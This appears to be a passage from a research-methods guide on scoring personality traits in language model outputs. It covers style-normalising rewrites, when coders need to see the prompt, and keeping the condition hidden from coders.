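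One remedy is to have another model rewrite all the answers in the same style. Chae and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, to do this with their research proposals. Rewriting suits proposals because the ideas matter more than the wording, but in a trait study the wording may be part of what is being measured. An exclamation mark can be evidence of extraversion, for example, and a uniform style would remove it. The rewriting model could also add a tone of its own. It is safer to score both the original and rewritten answers and report how much the difference between conditions shrinks.

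### When the coder needs the prompt

Some answers are easy to misread without the question. One question in the study by Bhandari and colleagues was about a friend who arrived late to help with a move. The model steered toward agreeableness began its answer, "I'm glad he finally arrived!" This is forgiving in context, but on its own it could come from someone impatient, so a coder who sees only the answer may give it a lower agreeableness score than it deserves.

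If every condition received the same question, the laboratory can show it to coders without revealing the condition, but it should hide the persona or steering instructions. In an interview, the questions may differ between conditions because the interviewer responds to the answers, and those differences may hint at the condition. The laboratory can then give one group of coders the full conversation and another group only the model's side. If the groups report similar differences between conditions, the missing context and the interviewer's hints probably mattered little. If they don't, the laboratory should report both results, because it cannot tell from the scores alone whether the first group was biased or the second lacked context it needed.

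Hiding an instruction from the coder can also change what the score means. If a user asks for a cruel villain's speech and the model writes a good one, a coder who does not see the request may score the model as hostile when only the character is. For such tasks the coder needs to know what the user asked for, and the laboratory can compare only answers to the same request.
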